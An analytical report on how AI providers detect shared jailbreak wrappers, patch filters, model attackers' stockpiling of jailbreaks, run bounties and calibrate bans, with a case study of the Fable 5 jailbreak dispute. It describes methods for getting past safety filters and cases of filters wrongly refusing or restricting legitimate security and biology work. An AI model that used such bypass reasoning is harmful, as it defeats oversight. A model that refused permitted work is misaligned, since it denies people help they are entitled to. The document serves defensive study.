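A shared universal jailbreak is usually a text with a fixed wrapper and a place where each user inserts a request. The requests may be unrelated, but the same wrapper will appear on accounts that share no payment card, device or network. A provider can look for the wrapper by comparing prompts from all users, as the defence Blacklight does with images, provided that the comparison ignores the inserted requests.

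Repeated text is often innocent, as with app templates and class assignments. Comparing meanings doesn't single out the jailbreaks, since most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and role-play. The provider therefore has to find out whether a repeated text is a jailbreak.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a test that does this by checking what the text makes a model do:

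1. A moderation filter picks out prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the wrapper from the request. It was right 95% of the time.
3. The system combines the wrapper with ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model that would normally refuse them.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the wrapper a jailbreak.

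Counting kinds of harm matters because a long violent story may get a violent continuation whatever request the system inserts. That would produce ten harmful answers but only one kind of harm. An app's recipe template should produce no harmful answers.

The test caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, while wrongly labelling 1% of harmless prompts. That error rate is too high for automatic bans, and Piet and colleagues suggest using the test to flag possible new threats for human analysts. The test also can't start if the jailbreak fools the moderation filter in the first step, so a provider would benefit from using a different filter there from the one that let the request through.

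A confirmed wrapper on an account shows that the account's owner had the text. The owner may have helped develop it or copied it from a website.

### A detector that retrains itself

Piet and colleagues also tested whether a detector can keep up as new jailbreaks replace old ones. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' project. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 prompts from that project, and only about a third were jailbreaks that people could reuse with any request.

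The other 3,000 came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws imitated novices, who choose the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who choose the ones gaining votes fastest.

A detector trained only once, on the first month of traffic, missed 4.2% of the later jailbreaks when set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests. A second version was retrained every week on all the traffic so far, using its own earlier verdicts as labels, and missed only 0.3%. Using labels from people instead gave the same result, so the detector could adapt without anyone labelling new examples.

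However, the self-trained detector needed enough human labels to start with. With one week of labels instead of a month, and a looser limit of 0.3% false alarms, it missed 2.7%, and monthly retraining made it hardly better than a detector that was never updated. It also handled sudden change badly, catching 9% and 12% of the prompts from two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data, compared with 40% and 59% for the wrapper test.

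These results are most relevant to jailbreaks that circulate widely. The 3,000 samples from JailbreakChat contain only 76 different wrappers, so the detector processed many of them repeatedly. It would not have this repeated exposure to a jailbreak that a coalition keeps private.

Self-training could also work poorly when jailbreaks are rare. In this dataset, one request in six was a jailbreak. If the share were 1 in 10,000, most of the requests that the detector labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and it would then train on those wrong labels. A provider would probably need people, or the wrapper test, to check the labels before training.

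### Patching after the first sighting

Finding a shared jailbreak is useful mainly because the provider can then block it for everyone, including coalition members it has never identified. The best response also blocks variations of the text, since Shen and colleagues found that lightly reworded jailbreaks often worked again. To do this, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and trains the filter on them.

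Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from one of its earlier exercises with outside testers. It split the prompts by date, trained a new filter on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a coalition's next attacks would.

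The downside was more false alarms for people who ask difficult biology questions. On one set of harmless graduate-level questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples to the training data could probably correct this, but a provider that patches every few days has little time to do so.

Fast patching gives a coalition less use from each jailbreak it finds. The oldest of the five most effective jailbreaks in the 2023 study had been online for more than 240 days. If a group needs 1,000 attempts to find a jailbreak, that works out to about four attempts for each day of use if the jailbreak lasts 240 days, and 500 if the provider blocks it after two. In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks for its weapons-related filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

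### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

Fast patching also gives attackers a reason to hold back. If using a jailbreak exposes it, an attacker may prefer to keep a good one until it is worth more. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* puts this into a simple model. An attacker can use a jailbreak today, for a value of 1, or wait Δ months for a more capable AI model. The expected value of waiting is

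U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which halves every h months. The second is what the attacker can gain if it does, which grows by 1 each time AI capabilities double, every τ months. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, which gives these results:

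| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 7.8 |

The last row uses an estimate for secret flaws in ordinary software, half of which stay secret for about five years. Safety filters change much faster. Anthropic changed Fable's several times within six months, and a jailbreak that works on one new version may not work on the next. If jailbreaks had a half-life of six months, an attacker would gain only 20% by waiting, which many criminals would give up to be paid sooner.

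Group size also affects whether attackers can stockpile jailbreaks. With a 1% weekly chance of exposure per person and no other risks, a jailbreak known to one person has a half-life of about 16 months, and the best strategy in the model is to wait a year and a half before using it. If 100 people know it, the half-life is five days, and the best strategy is to use it immediately. Small, disciplined teams are therefore the most likely to stockpile, while forum crowds can hardly do so.

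A provider's two main defences have opposite effects on whether an attacker uses a jailbreak now or saves it. If the provider blocks jailbreaks soon after their first use, an attacker loses a jailbreak by using it and has more reason to save it for something important. Regularly retraining or replacing the filter makes unused jailbreaks stop working sooner too, so attackers have more reason to use them early.

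If the argument is right, filters look stronger than they are because statistics on observed attempts leave out the best attacks. The number of successful jailbreaks observed could fall because the filter has improved or because the most skilled attackers are waiting. The essay offers no direct evidence of stockpiling and calls it only "reasonably likely". A provider can depend less on the assumption by relying more on paid testers, who earn nothing by holding back. It can also watch for a jump in successful attacks just after it releases a much more capable model, when attackers would use the jailbreaks they had saved.

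### Bounties and exchange between companies

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to report weaknesses. In May 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its filters against content on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked more broadly and preserved more of the model's ability. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours could earn $520 an hour.

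A $26,000 bounty split among a hundred people is only $260 each, so it may not persuade a whole coalition to report what it found. But a member who reports it alone can keep the full amount. The bounty also makes a jailbreak difficult to resell, because anyone who buys it for $500 on the black market could try to claim the bounty with it. Anthropic therefore expected that a seller would have to choose a small circle of trusted buyers.

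A bounty works only for people who want the money more than the jailbreak, and only while it is competitive. They also have to trust that the provider won't ban them for testing. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets, partly to find out whether jailbreaks sell for more than it offers. In June 2026 it opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

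Companies could also help each other, because coalitions target more than one provider. Storm-2139's members appear to have targeted Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, according to teiss. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks written for ChatGPT often worked on other companies' models. A wrapper that one company has confirmed is therefore worth testing at the others, and companies can share it without revealing anything about the customers who sent it.

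Sharing a working jailbreak is risky because everyone who receives it can leak it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a central process in which US government agencies would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and coordinate what to disclose. It also recommends monthly meetings between the agencies and model providers. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.

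### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Sharing a finding doesn't show how serious it is. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating an attack on one of them. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

The finding reached US officials, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

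The government treated the finding as a serious security failure. SOFX's *Fable 5 Jailbreak Dispute Triggers First U.S. Export Ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, said officials had warned Anthropic's chief executive about a jailbreak that a trusted partner had identified. According to CNAS, the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model.

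Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as simple and previously known, and objected that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration.

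Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The published evidence supports Anthropic on this finding, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The government's worry was easier to defend on 12 June than two weeks later, because nobody could yet be sure how much further the method might extend. An export order was still a poor tool because it separated users by nationality, which has little to do with whether they would misuse a jailbreak, and left defenders without the model for more than two weeks.

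### Scoring how far a jailbreak has spread

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four questions:

| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
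| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique works for many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a real attack? | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

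If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 because, by Anthropic's account of its tests, weaker models could do the same. That score wouldn't independently confirm Anthropic's view, because the company proposed the scale after making that argument. The draft partly guards against scores that are too low by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it.

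Discoverability is the axis that matters most for coalitions. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Zero is reasonable only if nobody else has found the jailbreak, which the reporter can't know. CNAS proposes a similar axis called diffusion, where groups that share methods explicitly fall between a single sophisticated team and open publication.

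A provider can partly measure this spread by searching its stored traffic for the text of a reported jailbreak wrapper and counting the unrelated accounts that have used it. It can then raise the score as that count grows. The search would find nothing if a coalition had the jailbreak but had not yet used it.

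## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

When a provider searches its stored traffic for a known jailbreak, some of the accounts it finds will belong to people who copied the text from a website and tried it once. The provider should match its response to the strength of its suspicion, with options ranging from delaying an answer to permanently closing the account. A suspicion far too weak to justify a ban may still justify a short delay.

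### A rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that an account is probing, which the provider estimates from flags and other evidence. Let C1 be the harm a response does to an innocent user, and C2 the harm it prevents if the user is probing.

If the provider responds, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C1, because the user may be innocent. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × C2, because the user may be a prober who carries on. Responding is better when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

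p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Suppose C2 is 900, in arbitrary units. A ban that costs an innocent user 100 then requires a probability above 100/1,000, or 10%. Diverting a request to a weaker model, at a cost of 1, requires only 1/901, or about 0.1%. Applied to examples from earlier sections, the rule gives these results:

| Evidence | Chance of probing | Divert? | Ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert for two flags within an hour | 0.08% | No | No |
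| An alarm from the *Magnet* detector | 0.21% | Yes | No |
| Five flags in ten requests, allowing for professionals | 9% | Yes | No |
| Five flags in ten requests, ignoring professionals | 93% | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same record. A provider that did not consider penetration testers and toxicology students would confidently ban the account, even though ten out of eleven such accounts belong to innocent users.

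The rule can be harsh even when a provider applies it correctly. At exactly 10%, nine of every ten people the provider bans have done nothing wrong. The rule allows this because nine wrongful bans, at 100 each, add up to the same harm as one prober. Anyone who thinks punishing an innocent person is wrong in itself, beyond the inconvenience, has to give C1 a higher value.

Nobody can measure C1 and C2 precisely, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. If C2 were 90, a ban would require a probability of 53%. If C2 were 90,000, a probability of about 0.1% would be enough. C2 is also an average over everyone who probes, including curious users who would never have harmed anyone. C2 should be much higher for probing about pathogens than for probing about swear words.

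The rule also assumes that the response is fully effective. If a banned attacker opens another account half the time, the ban prevents only 450 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

The assumption causes a bigger problem when a provider has several responses to choose from. If a diversion and a ban both prevented all the harm, the provider would never have a reason to ban anyone, because the diversion would achieve the same result at a hundredth of the cost. A ban makes sense only if it prevents enough additional harm. In this hypothetical comparison, each response prevents more than the one above it:

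| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Harm prevented | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 1 | 450 | 0.2% | – |
| One-week suspension | 20 | 630 | 3% | 10% |
| Ban | 100 | 810 | 11% | 31% |

A provider that compared the ban only with doing nothing would start banning at 11%, when a suspension would still be the better choice.

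Finally, the harm from mild responses can add up. Diverting one request does little harm, but diverting a security engineer's requests for a month may do her 30 units of harm. The original threshold of 0.1% would then rise to about 3%.

### Responses from mild to severe

One of the mildest responses is a delay. If a user is potentially breaking its rules, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

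A warning alone also leaves the user's access intact. OpenAI sends warnings for attempts to bypass safety filters, among other reasons, and may close the account if the violations continue. Warnings probably work well on curious users, who can just stop, but less well on a penetration tester who doesn't know which part of her work caused the warning. A determined attacker may move to another account.

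Diverting a request to a weaker model limits the harm from it while still giving the user an answer. Anthropic does this with Fable, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex, an early 2026 model for its coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Diversion prevents harm only to the extent that the weaker model is less useful to an attacker, so it prevents less as weaker models improve.

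OpenAI introduced a more targeted response with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to use a stricter refusal boundary when OpenAI switches it on. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do. OpenAI also lets its monitors consider more context for these users (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

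A novelist whom OpenAI wrongly considered risky might never notice the stricter boundary, because it doesn't affect ordinary writing, but a security engineer could lose much of her working day. C1 therefore varies greatly between users who receive the same response, and it is highest for the professionals who are most likely to be flagged.

Astra has a stricter setting for biology too, and scored 0.977 out of 1 on a test of safe responses with it switched on. OpenAI did not report how many harmless biology requests the model refuses with this setting on, which a provider would need to know to estimate C1.

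Besides the stricter boundary, the system card lists extra monitoring and a suggestion that the user apply for vetted access. More severe responses include restrictions on advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities and, "in higher-concern cases", suspension or a ban. OpenAI may take these steps even over dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders do similar work.

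Human review differs from the other responses because it is mainly a way to improve the estimate of p. OpenAI first sends accounts that reach its risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and people look at some of them. The rule can show when this is worth the expense. Suppose the only choices are a ban that works fully and doing nothing, with C1 at 100 and C2 at 900:

| Chance of probing | Better choice without a review | Expected harm of that choice |
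|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 9 |
| 10% | Either | 90 |
| 93% | Ban | 7 |

A perfect review would remove all of the expected harm, so it is worth up to 90 units at the ban threshold but only 7 or 9 far from it. Real reviewers make mistakes and read private conversations, which lowers the value of a review. Still, a provider with few reviewers should assign them to the accounts near this threshold rather than those with the most flags.

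### OpenAI's API rules

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so a response to one person can affect thousands of others. The general rules that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 work as follows:

1. A classifier sorts an organisation's requests by risk.
2. If the organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

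An organisation can protect its other customers by sending OpenAI a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. The organisation should make the code by scrambling an email address or internal user number, so that OpenAI never learns the person's name. OpenAI can then delay answers for one user or, after a high-confidence violation, block that user's identifier from its models. Such a block should require strong evidence, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

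The rules for cybersecurity are stricter. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the model while it reviews the activity. The suspension can cover a whole organisation if the organisation sends no identifiers.

The cybersecurity rules also mention seven days, but the period appears to have a different purpose. The general rules give an organisation seven days to fix the problem before it loses access. Under the cybersecurity rules, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before the seven days end, which suggests that the restriction itself lasts a week. A company that expects a week's notice could therefore find its app offline without warning.

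Cutting off a whole organisation is very hard to justify under the cost rule. Suppose an app has 5,000 customers, one of whom may be probing, and losing access does 20 units of harm to each of the others. The total is about 100,000 units, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Even if the prober's guilt were certain, the cut-off would be justified only if it prevented more harm than that, which is over a hundred times the 900 units in the earlier example. The best argument for the policy is that it gives companies a strong reason to send identifiers, which are optional.

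Anthropic and Meta also receive such codes, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel's documentation for a service that passes requests to several AI companies. For users who haven't signed in, Vercel tells developers to send a code for the session. A block on that code would presumably end with the session, so a prober could return a minute later. An identifier is only as reliable as the app's sign-up process, and OpenAI asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

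### Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep

As an extra safeguard for business customers with zero data retention, OpenAI blocks individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes after the answer has begun to appear. If these customers pass the thresholds, OpenAI can also cut off access for one user or the whole organisation. In principle, a provider can do this without storing conversations, by keeping a count of flags and discarding the text.

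However, a count alone can't show whether the flagged requests are related. When OpenAI published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) in August, its safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. The post previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal from this system.

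Projects with zero data retention now generally need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most sensitive cybersecurity model, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A customer can keep its conversations out of OpenAI's logs, but it usually can't use this model without some analysis of the customer's history.

### Account-level and request-level checks

In early 2026, when OpenAI's monitors restricted an account's access to GPT-5.3-Codex, the user could regain it by joining a vetted access programme. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone. It planned to rely less on account history and "to move from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases".

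Request-level checks appeal to honest users because an engineer who triggers the filter while examining malware can go straight back to fixing a web page. But they also let a prober keep trying, since earlier failures don't count against later requests.

The plan was not fully in place by June. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran extra checks if a single request looked risky or if an account had recently sent many risky requests. In the second case, the checks could apply to every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI also planned to let activity in Codex affect ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them.

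By late July, OpenAI's help page no longer included the account-level explanation and described only checks on individual requests. This change doesn't prove that the practice ended. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a blog post that draws on bug reports, described flags that persisted across unrelated sessions and after users logged out. Some of those reports may predate the July change.

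OpenAI's direction became clear in September, when Astra arrived with a stricter boundary for risky accounts. In November, the cybersecurity rules for the API still allowed account-level restrictions. OpenAI's monitors scan every conversation, so most of its checks may well be on individual requests, but the measures with the greatest consequences for a user still depend on the account's history.

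Even so, the June design contains a reasonable compromise. OpenAI used an account's history to decide how closely to check its answers, but decided whether to deliver each answer based on its content. A user under suspicion could still get help with a web page, only more slowly. This harms wrongly suspected users less than refusing whole categories of work would, though the delays would add up for someone running a coding agent all day.

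### Vetted access

A provider can also use vetted access to learn about people's work before their accounts accumulate flags. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in early 2026 and is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of cybersecurity products. The programme's two levels are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities.

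Approval can greatly change what a model will do. In OpenAI's tests of security tasks, Astra's completion rate rose with Blue from 2.4% to 92% for code that proves a vulnerability is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming (practice attacks that test a system's defences). Approval did not remove all limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity, even with Blue.

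In the earlier example, passing vetting lowered the odds that a professional's account was probing from 1:10 to 1:200, or about 0.5%. Under the cost rule, that is well below the 10% needed for a ban but still above the 0.1% needed for a diversion. But a diversion harms a security tester more than most users because it interrupts her main work. If the harm to her is 10 units instead of 1, the threshold for a diversion rises to 1.1%, and the provider should leave her requests alone.

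Many legitimate users can't get this access, or can get only part of it. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, secure their account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. The key makes sense because vetted accounts are valuable to thieves. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and rejected applicants can't find out why they were rejected or ask support to override the decision.

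Individuals can't apply for Red, which matters more than it did in September. By late November, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to Astra under Blue, unless the user belonged to an organisation with Red approval. The 92% figure therefore no longer applies to a freelance tester using Astra with Blue access. She can still get fewer refusals from the less capable GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI says it is working to offer the same on Astra.

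A freelance tester may face a further problem. OpenAI lets vetted users test other people's systems with explicit permission, which a contracted tester has. But its rules for organisations limit Daybreak to internal work and exclude "externally offered security services", which seems to cover selling security tests to other companies. OpenAI does have a separate partner programme for work that serves outside customers.

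For biology, OpenAI offers vetted access only through approved organisations. The toxicology student would need her university to take part, and a self-taught enthusiast has no organisation to apply on their behalf.

Vetting can also go wrong for people who qualify. OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process caused it to remove Blue access from some individuals, who had to apply again with no guarantee of success. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* reports that flagged accounts sometimes could not start verification at all. If those reports are accurate, the people who most needed to supply context could not do so. A provider that offers vetting as the remedy for false flags should ensure that flags don't block applications.

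### Visible and silent responses

Providers have to decide whether to tell a user about a restriction. A visible response gives a prober information, and Astra's safety testing offers some evidence that this matters. OpenAI told four outside testing companies which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI says this let them look for weaknesses "far more systematically than would have been possible through ordinary product access", although none of the four found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The companies received much more detail than a customer does, so the test doesn't show how much an ordinary notice helps a prober.

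A prober probably learns less at first if the provider doesn't disclose a restriction, especially when the restriction is a stricter boundary. A prober who doesn't know about it will measure the wrong boundary and may give up on wordings that would have worked elsewhere. But probers can discover a silent restriction by comparing answers, as with Fable 5's early silent degradation. A delay on every harmless request is another strong hint.

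Silent restrictions do more harm to honest users because they have no reason to suspect a restriction. A developer who unknowingly receives answers from a weaker model may spend hours looking for a fault in her own code. If the harm of a diversion rises from 1 to 10 as a result, the provider needs ten times as much suspicion to justify it. The developer also can't appeal or apply for vetted access if she doesn't know she needs to. In its accounts of Astra's stricter boundary, OpenAI doesn't mention telling users when the boundary comes into force, though it may prompt a risky user to apply for vetted access.

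Vague notices cause similar problems. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer received a warning with a two-week deadline and changed the app, but more than a week later still couldn't tell whether the account was safe. Another commenter guessed that OpenAI kept its exact limits secret to stop people from staying just within them. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described triggering automated enforcement while building a tool to export the company's own data. The appeal was over, but the developer still wanted to know how to avoid triggering it again. Both accounts are one-sided, but a better notice could answer the developers' questions.

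A provider doesn't have to choose between complete openness and silence, because some details help honest users much more than they help probers:

| Detail in the notice | Value to an honest user | Value to a prober |
|---|---|---|
| The account is under restriction | Explains poor answers and makes an appeal possible | Shows that the account has become less useful |
| The general subject, such as cybersecurity | Shows which work to check and where to apply for access | Very little |
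| The date when the restriction ends | Lets a business plan around it | Shows how long to wait |
| The request that caused it | Can reveal a faulty program or a stolen key | Shows which wording failed |
| The score and the threshold | Very little | Shows how close an attempt came |

Almost every notice should include the first three details, and none should include the last. Whether to include the request that caused the restriction is harder to decide. A provider could show it to verified organisations, which can check their own records for signs of a stolen key, and withhold it from new, unverified accounts.

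## Innocent users who are restricted or banned

A clear notice helps users most when the provider has restricted them by mistake. A collateral ban is a ban or restriction of a legitimate user. The provider may blame the wrong person because a thief used a stolen key or because a shared payment card linked strangers. It may also misread a user's purpose, as can happen to a penetration tester, or cut off everyone on an account because of one customer.

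Some bans follow the provider's rules but still affect harmless people. A student in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve breaks its regional rules by opening a Claude account, even if she only wants help with her homework. A reviewer who applies the rules will uphold her ban, so figures on successful appeals leave out people like her.

### Anthropic's count of bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its totals twice a year. The counts below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub, and the two percentages are calculated from those counts.

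| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

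In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either change alongside the figures. A wider definition probably isn't the reason, because the last two rows share the same description. The later rows may still be broader than the earlier ones, since the two 2025 editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two 2026 editions add violations of the terms of service and the regional rules.

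The 10.6% is not the share of bans that were wrong, and applying it to all bans would imply 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. Dividing the successful appeals by all bans gives 0.37%, which is not the error rate either.

The main problem is that nobody appealed 96.5% of the bans, and the people who did appeal are not typical. Someone who loses a free account may open another or switch to a competitor, while someone who loses years of work has a strong reason to appeal. Operators of fake accounts can also appeal, since appeals are free. People who appeal could therefore be more or less likely to be innocent than people who don't.

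Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026, and reading them at ten minutes each would take about 370 hours a day. A hurried reviewer may reject a good appeal or accept a false story. Some successful appeals may also come from people who did break a rule but were given a second chance.

A small calculation shows how little the published figures settle. Suppose that reviewers never reinstate anyone who broke the rules. The 42,000 successful appeals would then fit all of these situations:

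| Innocent users who appeal | Their appeals that reviewers accept | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 50% | Half | 168,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% | All | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 10% | Half | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | Half | 2.4 million | 21% |

The last row assumes that innocent users appeal no more often than anyone else. They may well appeal more often, so 21% is probably too high, but it is consistent with the totals.

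The totals also combine different kinds of decisions. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, account creation from an unsupported location and violations of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. A regional ban may require little more than the user's location, whereas a ban for probing requires a judgement about the user's purpose. If bans for probing make up a small share of the total, they could have a very high error rate without much effect on the overall figure.

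Finally, the figures count accounts, not people. Suppose a provider bans 20,000 fake accounts run by one operator and, by mistake, the accounts of 100 ordinary customers. About 0.5% of the bans would be wrongful, but 100 of the 101 people affected would be innocent.

### An audit that could find the error rate

To find out how many bans are wrong, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all of them, whether or not anyone had appealed. It could proceed as follows:

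1. Draw separate random samples for each ground, such as region, terms of service and attempts to get past a filter. If only 1% of bans concerned probing, a single sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them.
2. Mix in some accounts that the company looked at and left open, so reviewers can't assume that every account in front of them is guilty.
3. Have people who took no part in the original decisions judge each account on the full record.
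4. Contact the users in the unclear cases and check what they say, for example by asking a penetration tester for the contract.

If reviewers found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000 bans issued for the same reason, the true error rate for such bans would probably be between about 2% and 4%. Some cases would stay open because the user never replied, and auditors would need to count these separately to report the results honestly. The fourth step is expensive, but without it the auditors would repeat the original mistake whenever the conversation alone doesn't show who had permission to do what.

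OpenAI already does part of this work. According to its EU transparency report for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and human agents typically judge the individual violations that can lead to termination. Human agents also review appeals, and human raters periodically check the automated systems' outputs. The report's section on accuracy and possible error rates describes staff training and an improved moderation model, but gives no rate of mistaken terminations.

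OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide totals like Anthropic's. OpenAI does publish moderation data for the EU. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI files warnings under "suspension" and may count several actions for one piece of content, which complicates comparison with Anthropic's data. A user who received a warning and kept full access would appear in the same category as one who lost the account for a week. Google does not appear to publish comparable totals for Gemini, its AI model.

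### The user who took apart his own television

The best-documented mistaken ban of autumn 2026 involved a security researcher, posting as log4j, who had been reverse engineering a Samsung television. Reverse engineering here means working out how the television's software functions without its source code. Some of the evidence comes from the researcher and some from OpenAI, and the two sources support different claims.

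| Date in 2026 | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| About 21 October | The researcher published an analysis of a 2025 television | The researcher, in public posts |
| 23 October | OpenAI had closed the account for "cyber abuse", at a cost of about $500 | The researcher |
| 26 October | Blocks on reverse engineering were mostly accidental | An OpenAI engineer, speaking generally |
| 3 November | OpenAI had closed the account by mistake and restored it | An email from OpenAI, in a screenshot the researcher posted |

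The researcher said that he had used OpenAI's tools only for local work on his own device, and never to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check that without seeing the conversations. Two days after the ban, *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) reported what he said he had found in the television.

*Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reported OpenAI's public position, which came from one of its engineers, Tarun Gogineni. He attributed the blocks to "difficult decision boundaries", said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with its coding tool Codex, and promised a fix. He was answering complaints in general and did not confirm anything about this account.

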